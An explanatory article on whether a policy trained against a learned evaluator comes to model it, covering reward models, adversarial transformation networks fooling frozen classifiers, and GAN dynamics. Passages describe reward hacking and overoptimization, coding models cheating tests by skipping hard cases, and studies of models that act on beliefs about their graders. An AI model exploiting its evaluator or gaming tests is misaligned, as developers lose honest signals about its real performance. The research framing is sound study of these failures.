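# Whether training against a learned evaluator gives a model an implicit model of that evaluator

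## What an evaluator's feedback teaches, and what would count as a model of the evaluator

A learned evaluator is a neural network whose score serves as the training target for another system. The most familiar kind is the reward model. People, or sometimes another AI, judge many chatbot answers, and a network learns to predict those judgments. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that this network scores highly. In generative adversarial networks (GANs), which make images, the evaluator is called a discriminator. It learns to tell real photographs from images that a second network, the generator, makes from random noise, while the generator trains to raise the discriminator's score. An image classifier also becomes an evaluator when someone trains a second network to make pictures that the classifier mislabels. The general word for the system in training is *policy*, a term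 from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behavior using scores instead of worked examples.

Evaluators learn from finite data and make errors, and a policy that trains against one for long enough tends to exploit those errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how this usually happens with language models. As the reward model's score rises, the quality of the answers, measured by a more trusted "gold" reward, improves at first and later declines. Training past that turning point is known as overoptimization. By then the policy's answers suit the evaluator better than they suit the task, so the policy has evidently picked up something about that particular evaluator. It may have learned a handful of habits that happen to score well, or something closer to a copy of the evaluator, which it could use to predict how an answer would score.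 These possibilities look alike under training conditions, but could lead to very different behavior once the evaluator changes or is removed.

### How the score reaches the weights

A policy with parameters θ (its weights) produces an output y, and the evaluator gives that output a score r(y). Training adjusts θ to increase r(y). There are two standard ways to find the adjustment.

Where the output is continuous, as an image is, the developers can plug the policy's output straight into the evaluator and differentiate through both networks with the chain rule:

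∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂y)(∂y/∂θ)

The factor ∂r/∂y is the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the output would raise the score fastest. For a picture, it specifies a change to each pixel value, such as making one area slightly brighter and another slightly less red. The factor ∂y/∂θ converts those changes into changes to the weights.

Text does not allow this directly, because nobody can change a word by one percent. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) notes that discrete random variables have no derivative of this kind, though researchers have proposed workarounds that replace the discrete choice with a "relaxed", continuous one. The usual alternative is score-only feedback, and its simplest form is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The policy produces an output at random, the evaluator scores it, and the weights move by an amount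 proportional to

r(y) · ∇log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to the output y, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. A higher positive score moves the weights further in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that this method requires only sample values of the function, whereas the chain-rule method requires its derivatives. A neural network, a software test and a person with a keypad would therefore all cause the same update if they returned the same number.

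Per update, input gradients give a policy far more information about its evaluator than scores do. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input gradient holds 150,528 numbers, while the score is one number. But where both methods apply, they estimate the same quantity. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) derive both in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* and show that, under mild conditions, each is correct on average. Schulman and colleagues report that score-only estimates tend to vary more, and that their variance often grows linearly with the number of dimensions in the output. A policy with score-only feedback therefore needs many more samples to reach the same result, and in practice may stop well short of it, though it could reach it in principle.

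With either kind of feedback, the evaluator shapes the policy's weights during training, and developers then normally run the policy without it. Even during training, the score is not an input to the policy and is used only to calculate changes to the weights. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers the general case, in which a network is trained using a search over some function so that it can later produce answers directly, without access to that function. In one example, which involves compressing images of handwritten digits, the trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. Some systems do keep the evaluator after training, and use it to score several candidate answers or to take a few gradient steps on one before replying. In those systems, information about the evaluator can come directly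 from the evaluator itself.

### A policy that stores one number

Suppose an evaluator r(y) = −(y − 3)² gives its highest score, zero, to the output 3, and the policy outputs its single parameter unchanged, so that y = θ. Training a policy this simple is the same as an ordinary gradient search for the best y, as Amos remarks.

Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The input gradient is −2(y − 3), which equals 6 at the start, so the first step moves θ to 0.6. The gradient there is 4.8, so the second step moves θ to 1.08, and the third moves it to 1.464. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. After twenty steps θ is about 2.97 and still approaching 3.

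Score-only feedback gives a noisier estimate of the same gradient. The policy now has to try different outputs, so let it draw y from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, for which ∇log π(y) is y − θ. Suppose that at θ = 0 it draws 1 and then −1. The scores are −4 and −16, and the corresponding updates are −4 × 1 = −4 and −16 × −1 = +16. The first draw pushes θ the wrong way, but the two updates average +6, which is exactly the input gradient. The match is exact because these draws are symmetrical; with random draws, the average would settle near 6 only over many tries. A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline from the score, typically the average score, which here is −10. The adjusted scores are then +6 and −6, and both draws give an update of +6.

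After training, the policy consists of the number 3. The evaluators −5(y − 3)² and −|y − 3| also have their maximum at 3 and would have produced the same policy. An evaluator with a second, taller peak at 50 might have too, because a search that starts at 0 and follows the slope uphill stops at the nearer peak. Nobody could tell from θ = 3 which of these evaluators trained the policy, or what score that evaluator would give the output 4.

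The feedback contained more information than that. Someone who had recorded the gradients 6, 4.8 and 3.84, and the points where they occurred, would see that the slope falls linearly and could reconstruct the whole parabola up to a constant. The policy kept no such record, since each update overwrote the previous value of θ. Training feedback can therefore contain a good deal of information about the evaluator even if the trained model retains very little of it.

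### From one answer to a rule for answers

Reward models score an answer to a prompt, so a fairer toy example should include a prompt. Let r(x, y) = −(y − wx)², where x is the prompt and w is a fixed number inside the evaluator, and let the policy be y = θx. The gradient with respect to θ is 2x²(w − θ), which for any nonzero prompt is zero only when θ = w. If w is 2, training on prompts between 0 and 3 produces a policy that answers the prompt 5 with 10, the answer the evaluator would score highest, even though training included no prompts above 3. The policy has learned the best-answer map, the rule that takes each prompt to the answer the evaluator scores highest.

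This looks much more like having a model of the evaluator. The policy's one parameter now equals the evaluator's one parameter, and it gives the right answer in new cases. But consider two imperfect answers to the prompt 5, say 9 and 12. The evaluator gives −1 to 9 and −4 to 12. A lopsided evaluator, which multiplies the deduction by ten whenever an answer falls short, would give −10 to 9 and still −4 to 12, and so would rank them the other way round. Both evaluators train the policy to exactly θ = 2. The best-answer map records where every peak lies and nothing about the slopes around it. (A policy that answers at random can hold more, because under a common form of reward training the ratios between its probabilities encode differences in reward.)

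### Implicit and explicit models

As a working definition, an implicit model of an evaluator is information about the evaluator that training has built into the policy's behavior or weights. An explicit model is a component of the policy that represents the evaluator and that the rest of the policy can query about outputs it has not yet tried. The policy with θ = 2 has only an implicit model. It multiplies by two, and that operation cannot take the candidate answer 9 and return a score. A different policy could generate ten candidates, score each with its own internal scoring function, and output the highest-scoring one. The two policies might give the same answer on every prompt. Philosophers have more demanding accounts of what makes a representation explicit, but these two conditions are enough here.

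This definition is easy to meet, and even θ = 3 counts as a minimal implicit model. The more interesting questions are how much information the policy holds and whether that information is specific to this evaluator or only about the task. A policy that writes good summaries carries some information about every evaluator that scores good summaries highly. It has clearly learned something specific to one evaluator only when its outputs fit that evaluator's errors.

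A model can have an implicit model of its evaluator without an explicit one. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a coding model can cheat its tests out of a narrow learned habit, such as always adding a marker that skips the difficult ones, without reasoning about how its reward is determined. Their longer paper uses "reward-seeking" only for a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it, which requires both having an explicit model and using it.

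*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a related distinction about trained systems that search for outputs that do well on an internal objective. The training objective can enter such a system by internalization, where weight updates build it into the internal objective. It can also enter by modeling, where it becomes part of what the system represents about the world, possibly through its inputs, while the internal objective stays the same. The distinction does not apply to the policy with θ = 2, which does no searching and has no internal objective. The point about inputs does matter for language models, because they can read about graders and reward models before any reward training starts. An explicit model of the evaluator found in a language model therefore need not come from the evaluator's feedback.

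### Four tests

The swap test checks whether a policy has learned something peculiar to its own evaluator by scoring the policy's outputs with a different evaluator that is equally accurate on ordinary inputs. A clear drop in the score means the outputs depend on features of the original evaluator that the replacement lacks. If the score stays about the same, the policy may have learned only what the two evaluators have in common, which could simply be the task. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that equally accurate evaluators can differ enough for this test to work. Its 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Reward models from a different pretraining run gave significantly lower scores to the outputs that one model had ranked highest.

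The swap test can mislead if the replacement evaluator has the same errors as the original, because a policy that exploits those errors will show no drop in score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that using a new random seed, or even a new model, does not guarantee different errors. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed with each other more. The test can also show a drop when no policy has been trained, because picking the top few outputs by any imperfect judge will produce a drop under a second judge. A drop is therefore evidence about a policy's weights only if the policy produced its outputs on fresh inputs with the evaluator disconnected.

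The recovery test tries to reconstruct the evaluator from the trained policy's outputs or probabilities, then checks the reconstruction against the real evaluator on outputs the policy did not produce. Success means that an outsider can extract the information, which establishes an implicit model but leaves open whether the policy has an explicit one. Failure may mean that the information is missing, or only that the reconstruction method was poor. The test can also mislead because many evaluators can fit the same behavior, as with the one-number policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives another example, in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and nothing else turns it on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight then behave identically, so a reconstruction could name the wrong objective and still fit every observation. Only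 a setting where the button can be pressed without lighting the lamp, or the lamp can light without the button, would expose the mistake.

In the probe test, experimenters train a small network, the probe, to predict the evaluator's score from the policy's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. They then check whether the policy uses the information the probe reads, for instance by erasing it and seeing whether the policy's behavior changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this second step is needed because activations can hold leftover information that no later computation uses. If the probe can read the score and erasing it changes the policy's behavior, that is evidence that the policy represents the score explicitly. If the probe finds nothing, the score may be absent or may be encoded in a form too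 complex for a simple probe to read.

The first half alone can mislead badly, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows. The researchers trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help. A probe on the simplest of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.2% of the time, against 82.4% for a comparable network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When the researchers started from random representations instead, accuracy in a similar comparison fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. Anyone probing a language policy should therefore run the same probe on the reference model, the model before reward training, and count only the difference.

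Checking for use is harder, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes several ways to do it by intervening on activations. In a recent attempt close to the case at issue, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that under 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. Setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time cut accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. They call this preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) also uses a lightweight probe to estimate expected reward from a policy's internal states.

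Neither result shows that the policy has a model of a learned evaluator. The reward in Xu and colleagues' experiments is whether the final answer is correct, and the probe predicts the policy's own chance of success, which a network could track by estimating the problem's difficulty. A stricter test would give the policy answers it would never write itself and check whether its activations predict their scores.

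The last test, the changed-evaluator test, checks most directly for an explicit model. Experimenters inform the policy that its evaluator now rewards something different, do no further reward training, and see whether its behavior shifts. If it does, some representation of the evaluator must be steering the behavior. If it does not, the old evaluator's preferences may be built in as fixed habits, like the 2 in y = 2x, or the new information may not have taken effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the second problem in its models, which could state the new belief when questioned but often failed to apply it to a task.

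Their paper is also the best guide to how passing the test can mislead. A model told that graders reward one coding style may adopt it because it infers that users want that style too, in which case it is being helpful rather than deferring to the grader. The researchers therefore train two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a style and users prefer its alternative; in the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then measure how far behavior follows the grader between the two. They use training documents rather than a line in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt, or treat it as a test and respond to what it thinks the testers want. Even a clean pass does not establish that reward training created the representation. To show that, experimenters have to compare versions of the model from before and after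 training, or from early and late in the run. The test also requires a policy that can take in a claim about its evaluator, so it cannot be run on a GAN generator whose only input is random noise.

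## Networks trained to fool a frozen image classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would notice little difference. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly thirty ways to make them. Most search separately for each image, following the classifier's input gradient for a few steps, and need access to the classifier throughout. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) replaced the search with a trained network that alters any image in a single pass. Later methods fool classifiers more often, but this early experiment is unusually clean because the evaluator is a classifier whose weights never change, and the network learns about it only through training.

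### The training signal

An Adversarial Transformation Network, or ATN, takes an image x and outputs an altered image x′. Training adjusts the ATN's weights to minimize

β · distance(x′, x) + distance(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and β sets that term's weight. In the second term, f(x′) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels, t is the label the ATN should make the classifier choose, and r builds the list of probabilities the ATN should aim for.

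Suppose the classifier gives an image of a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8, 0.01 for 7 and 0.04 for all other digits together. If the target is 7, Baluja and Fischer set the entry for 7 to 1.5 times the highest probability, or 1.20, and rescale the list to sum to one. The goal is then about 0.55 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The ATN has to make 7 the most likely digit and keep the others in their original order, so it gains nothing by just erasing the 3.

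Training backpropagates the error through the frozen classifier into the ATN. The images need no labels, because the training target comes from the classifier's own output. Once training ends, the ATN runs without the classifier. Baluja and Fischer mention that REINFORCE could train an ATN from scores alone, but they did not try it.

The closeness term affects how much such a network can store. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, describe the ideal adversary as one that moves each input x to the point z that maximizes

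L(z) − λ‖z − x‖²

where L is the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, and λ is the price of moving. This is a best-answer map with a penalty attached. At an interior maximum, the slope of L has to balance the pull of the penalty, so ∇L(z) = 2λ(z − x). The change made to each input is therefore proportional to the classifier's input gradient at the point where the input ends up. Someone who knew λ and had a perfect adversary could read those gradients straight off its outputs.

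The evaluators −(y − 3)² and −5(y − 3)² both train a one-number policy to the answer 3. With a penalty (λ = 1) for moving away from a starting point of 1, the best answer becomes 2 under the first evaluator and about 2.67 under the second. The penalty makes the trained policy depend on the evaluator's steepness as well as the location of its peak. Real networks only approximate this ideal. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that any λ low enough to allow a strong adversary leaves many local peaks, and they give an example where gradient searches from two nearby points end at different peaks.

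### Results on handwritten digits

Baluja and Fischer ran their main experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They trained ten ATNs, one for each target digit, against the same classifier, and repeated this for three ATN designs and three values of β. They did not count images that the classifier already gave the target label.

With β at 0.010, the ATNs induced the target label 61.8% to 69.1% of the time, depending on the design. This rose to 77.7% to 84.1% at 0.005 and 89.2% to 95.9% at 0.001. A lower β allows larger changes, so the digits became harder to recognize as β fell. The ATNs typically darkened a patch on a light stroke and left the empty parts of the image alone. When an ATN succeeded, the classifier ranked the original digit second at least 91.7% of the time.

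We can't tell from these figures alone whether the network learned about this classifier or only about digits, because a network that had learned to draw convincing 7s would also do well.

### Swapping the classifier

Baluja and Fischer trained four more classifiers on the same data, all about as accurate as the first. They took the altered images from a set of ATNs with β at 0.005 and, with no further training, tested them on all five classifiers. They later trained new ATNs against three of the classifiers at once. In the table, A is the original target, and the last column gives the results of the new ATNs, also with β at 0.005.

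| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Success of ATNs trained on A | Success of ATNs trained on A, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (original target) | 98.6% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| B (same architecture as A, different random start) | 98.5% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| C (different architecture) | 98.9% | 16.1% | 88.1% |
| D (different architecture) | 99.1% | 7.7% | 82.7% |
| E (different architecture) | 98.5% | 28.9% | 64.1% |

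The comparison between A and B is the most informative. The two classifiers have the same layers, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy, and differ only in the random numbers from which training started. An ATN that had learned only about digits, or about classifiers of this design, should have fooled both about equally often. The drop from 82.5% to 15.7% means that the ATNs' weights contained information about how A in particular had turned out. Since the classifier was disconnected when they ran, the information cannot have come from anywhere else. (Reward models that differ only in random seed allow the same comparison for language models.)

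The drop probably overstates how different the two classifiers are. The network is trained to make the target digit only 1.5 times as probable as the runner-up while changing the image as little as possible, so many altered images may lie just over A's boundary between two digits. If B's boundary is slightly further away, an image that moves most of the way toward it still counts as a failure.

The transfer rates are low, but they are far above what unaltered images would produce. Classifier B mislabels 1.5% of ordinary digits, and those errors are spread over nine wrong labels, so it would give an unaltered image one particular wrong label about 0.17% of the time. For D the figure is 0.1%, and the ATNs reached 7.7%. General damage to the images is a poor explanation, because when the ATNs did fool D, the true digit still came second 85% of the time, which would be very unlikely if the images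 were ruined. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) also found that MNIST networks were fairly robust to random changes but were often fooled by adversarial changes made for a sibling network. Some of what the ATNs learned from A therefore applied to the other classifiers too.

Training against three classifiers shifted the balance toward information that classifiers share. Success on B and E, which weren't used in training, more than doubled. This doesn't seem to be only because the new ATNs made bigger changes, as they might with three classifier terms set against a single closeness term. When Baluja and Fischer raised β to 0.010, which restricts the changes, success on B and E rose to 37.9% and 70.2%, while success on the three training classifiers fell. At the lower setting, the ATNs appear to have used the extra freedom to exploit those three,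 much as a language model can overoptimize against its reward model. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares only two settings.

### What the networks could and could not do

In another experiment, the ATNs received the classifier's hidden state (the activations of its second-to-last layer) for the unaltered image. If the ATNs had lacked information about the classifier, this should have helped them fool it. Across the nine combinations of design and β, the success rate rose in five and fell in four, and the largest change was a gain of 6.3 percentage points. The benefit was clearer for keeping the original digit in second place, which improved in all nine combinations by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Perhaps the ATNs' weights already held most of the information needed to fool the classifier. It is also possible that activations for the original image reveal little about how the classifier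 will treat an altered one.

The ATNs did less well on unusual inputs. Baluja and Fischer applied all ten in sequence, each to the output of the one before. For 741 of 1,000 images, every ATN in the chain still made the classifier output its target label, but the chain did not preserve the order of the other labels. If the ATN for 0 alters an 8, and the ATN for 1 then alters the result, the classifier should rank 1 first, 0 second and 8 third. But the second ATN tended to destroy the subtle changes that had made the classifier read the image as a 0. A network with an explicit model of the classifier could have detected those changes and preserved them. The ATNs behaved more as if they had learned habits for altering ordinary digits. Baluja and Fischer did not probe the ATNs' activations for anything resembling the classifier's score, and the changed-evaluator test does not apply to a network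 whose only input is images.

The habits can be very simple. Baluja and Fischer also attacked Inception ResNet v2, a classifier of photographs with 1,000 labels. ATNs that redrew the whole picture induced the chosen label between 56.6% and 92.1% of the time. Some ATNs that output only a change to add to the picture learned to ignore the picture almost entirely and add the same pattern every time, which makes them close to a policy that stores one number. When the target was "soccer ball", the pattern looked like part of a soccer ball.

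Baluja and Fischer suggest that this network distilled the classifier's own representation of a soccer ball. But a faint soccer ball would probably raise the soccer-ball score of any competent classifier, and they report no swap test on photographs.

### How much belongs to the data

Researchers had been arguing about the same issue for adversarial examples in general. One view, associated with Ilyas and colleagues, is that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that are too faint for people to notice but useful for telling classes apart. On this view, any classifier trained on the data would learn those patterns, so the examples should transfer to other classifiers. Others see adversarial examples as bugs in one particular network.

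Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a classifier has many errors of its own as well as errors it shares with similar networks. An ordinary gradient search against a ResNet18, a common image classifier, produced the chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time on that network and 52.1% of the time on a freshly trained one. Nakkiran then made the search also favor images that ten other ResNet18s still labeled correctly. The new examples succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network and 0.8% of the time on a fresh one not used in the search. The search objective therefore determines which kind of error an attacker finds. The same is presumably true of training an ATN, so 15.7% is not a fixed measure of how much two such classifiers have in common.

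The size of the change also matters. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared each classifier they attacked with four others that differed only in random seed. The smallest successful changes were often specific to one network, while larger ones mostly exploited patterns that all the networks had learned. This suggests that a strict closeness term should favor changes that work on only one classifier, which would help explain why the original ATNs transferred poorly. But the ATNs trained on three classifiers transferred slightly better under the stricter setting, which does not fit this explanation.

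*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the errors that networks share to interference between features. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, so a change aimed at one feature disturbs others. In small artificial networks, where the best attack can be calculated, gradient search found attacks that closely matched it. Attack transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features converged. Similar training data tend to produce similar arrangements. On this account, what an ATN learns about its own classifier alone would include accidental details of how that classifier arranges its features.

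Adversarial examples can also contain information about the classifier they fool. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) comes close to testing whether the classifier can be recovered from them. Wallace trained a small network on 32 points with random labels, altered the points until the network got them wrong, and trained a second network on only the altered points and their wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly, and its decision boundary loosely matched the first network's.

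On photographs, adversarial images seem to reveal mainly what a classifier has in common with other classifiers. Nakkiran trained new networks on mislabeled adversarial images and tested them on ordinary ones. Their accuracy was 23.7% when the adversarial images came from the standard search and 2.5% when they came from the search designed to prevent transfer. An outsider who trained a network on an ATN's outputs in this way might get a reasonable digit classifier but miss the quirks that let the ATN fool the original. This is a guess, because neither Wallace nor Nakkiran used images from a trained generator.

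### Newer generators transfer much further

Attackers usually want transfer because it lets them fool a system they cannot inspect, and they have become better at achieving it. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) compared generators trained against a single classifier, VGG16, by testing them on 41 others. They counted any change of label as a success, which is easier than inducing a chosen label. GAP, an older method, takes its training signal from the classifier's final output, as an ATN does. It changed the label 59.2% of the time on average across 16 convolutional networks, the same family as VGG16. LTP, which trains the generator to disrupt a middle layer instead, reached 71.5%. Nakka and Alahi's own method targets one unit in that layer at a time and reached 84.0%.

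On seven vision transformers, which process images quite differently from convolutional networks, the same three methods had success rates of 16.0%, 15.5% and 25.0%. Most of what these generators learned from VGG16 therefore applied to other convolutional networks, and much less of it applied to image classifiers in general. Baluja and Fischer's digit classifiers did not show this effect of network family, since classifier B was harder to fool than classifier E.

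An attack can transfer to many networks without a detailed model of the evaluator. Nakka and Alahi found that LTP barely disturbed about 83% of the units in the layer it attacked. It put nearly the same circular texture on every image, and that texture happened to disrupt many networks.

Inducing a chosen label on an unfamiliar classifier is harder than merely causing an error, but recent generators sometimes succeed. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures at all. *AIM* (2025) reports that its generator, trained against a convolutional network, induced the chosen label on vision transformers 24.39% of the time, compared with 5.90% for the best earlier method. In the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the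 strongest targeted generator, M3D, succeeded 32.5% of the time on a standard vision transformer, compared with 0.1% for a label picked at random. Its success rate was 0.2% against a classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples. Part of M3D's success comes from training against two classifiers at once, which keeps it from fitting the errors of either too closely.

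## GAN generators and a discriminator that keeps changing

Unlike a frozen classifier, a GAN's discriminator is trained alongside the generator. By the time the generator has learned to exploit one of the discriminator's errors, further training may have corrected that error. Any model of the discriminator that the generator acquires could therefore be out of date within a few updates.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced this kind of training in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Let G(z) be the image that the generator G makes from noise z, and D(x) the probability that the discriminator D gives to an image x being real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

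V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. In the original experiments the two networks took turns, with one update each. (Developers often train the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, because log(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects everything the generator makes.)

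The generator never receives a real image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it learns only from gradients that pass through the discriminator. Because the discriminator changes during training, everything the generator learns about faces or digits comes from the input gradients of a long series of discriminators. A trained generator might contain a good deal of information about those discriminators, or only what they conveyed about the data.

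### The ideal end point

Suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains until it can't improve. Let p_data(x) be the probability density of image x in the real data, and p_G(x) its density in the generator's output. The image x then contributes

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. This is largest when p_data(x)/D(x) equals p_G(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives the optimal discriminator:

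D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

The optimal discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, and a score of 1 to a real image that the generator never makes. The optimal score depends on how the data compares with the current generator's output, so it changes whenever the generator does.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that when both networks are flexible enough to represent any function, the game has only one optimum, where the generator matches the data exactly and the discriminator scores every image 1/2. The generator then has a complete model of the data, but the final discriminator has no preferences for it to model. The discriminator's input gradient is zero and all images tie for the highest score, so there is no best-answer map to learn.

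But a score of 0.5 doesn't prove that training has reached this point. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a generator that makes only the digit 8, so convincingly that the discriminator gives its images 0.5 and training stalls. This failure is called mode collapse, because the generator covers only a few of the "modes", or kinds of sample, in the data. An optimal discriminator would detect it. If the ten digits are equally common in the data and the generator makes realistic 8s every time, an 8 is ten times as common in the generator's output as in the data. D* for an 8 is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, and every other digit scores 1. A score of 0.5 here means that the discriminator is weak, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that weak discriminators can miss such gaps.

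### What happens if the discriminator stops changing

Against a frozen discriminator, the best generator makes the same highest-scoring image whatever noise it receives, as Metz, Poole and colleagues point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). The networks trained to fool a frozen classifier had to stay close to the picture they started from, so their best answer differed from picture to picture. A GAN generator doesn't have to stay close to its noise, and the discriminator sees only the image, so the same image is best for every noise input. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them does equally well, as *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) proves. A generator trained to completion against a frozen discriminator would therefore be like the policy that stores one number.

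In normal training, the discriminator responds before the collapse is complete. Metz and colleagues describe each generator update as a partial collapse toward the image that currently scores highest. The discriminator then lowers that image's score, and the generator moves toward a different one. When they trained a plain GAN on points that formed eight clusters in a circle, the generator concentrated on one cluster at a time and rotated through them without settling. At any moment, such a generator probably reflects a recent discriminator more than the data as a whole.

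A similar contrast appears in language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a student model to imitate a teacher using only the teacher's text. A discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and its score is the student's reward. In one variant, the researchers trained the discriminator on an early student's output and then froze it. After about 300 training steps, the student began to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments) that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept training, the student remained stable for thousands of steps. A discriminator that keeps training can learn to reject overlong answers once the student starts writing them, so a habit that depends on errors in one version of the discriminator should soon stop raising the student's reward.

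A discriminator can also stop scoring the student's answers differently before the student matches the teacher. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) shows that, under the objective used in this kind of training, the discriminator does best by giving all the student's answers the same score, whatever their average score is. The student learns from score differences between its answers to the same prompt, so a discriminator could separate teacher from student very well and still give the student little to learn from.

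### A GAN with one parameter on each side

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduced GAN training to two parameters. All the real data lie at 0. The generator outputs its single parameter θ, and the discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, so its single parameter ψ is the slope of the score. A high score means "fake", so the generator trains to lower it, which is the same as raising a realness score of −ψx.

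In the game's simplest, linear form, both networks train on the product ψθ, which is the score of the generated point. The derivative of ψθ with respect to θ is ψ, and with respect to ψ it is θ. With step size η, the updates are

θ ← θ − ηψ

ψ ← ψ + ηθ

Training starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator, ψ = 0. In each round the generator updates first, and the discriminator then updates using the new θ. The step size is 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice but keeps the values whole numbers.

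| Round | Slope the generator trains on | θ after the round | ψ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 2 the generator's output matches the data. The discriminator can no longer distinguish real from generated, so its update is zero and its slope stays at 1. That slope pushes the generator off the data again in round 3. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the generator moves back through 0 and overshoots on the other side. After six rounds the generator's position and the discriminator's slope are back where they started, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

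Each generator update subtracts the current slope, so after T rounds

θ_T = θ_0 − η(ψ_0 + ψ_1 + … + ψ_{T−1})

After round 3, for instance, θ is 1 − (0 + 1 + 1) = −1. The generator is its starting value minus the sum of past discriminator slopes, and that sum is a poor guide to the current slope. θ is 0 after both round 2 and round 5, when the discriminator's slopes are 1 and −1, so the same generator goes with two discriminators that rank outputs in opposite orders. The individual slopes can't be recovered from the sum either. After six rounds they add up to zero, and the generator is identical to one that never trained.

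Smaller steps give a rounder loop, and with infinitely small steps θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair moves in a perfect circle. If both networks update at once instead of taking turns, the cross terms cancel and

(θ − ηψ)² + (ψ + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

The distance from the solution then grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) each round, and the pair spirals outward.

Real GANs don't all behave like this. Mescheder and colleagues note that these instabilities arise only when the data occupy a thin slice of the space of possible outputs, though photographs may well do this. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) describes an earlier, larger model that theorists can also solve exactly. In that model, the learning rates and noise levels determine whether training recovers the data, oscillates, fails or collapses.

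One remedy is to penalize the discriminator's slope. With a penalty of weight γ, the discriminator's update becomes ψ ← ψ + η(θ − γψ). Setting γ to 1 in the example leaves round 1 unchanged, with θ and ψ both at 1. In round 2 the generator moves to 0, the penalty cancels the leftover slope, and both numbers stay at 0 from then on. They settle this quickly only because of the chosen values. Mescheder and colleagues prove that such penalties also make larger GANs converge if training starts close enough to a solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents R3GAN, which penalizes the slope on both real and generated images. In the paper's tests, training diverged with the penalty on real images alone and became stable with both. *GAS* (2025) reuses R3GAN's training objective to speed up image generation with diffusion models.

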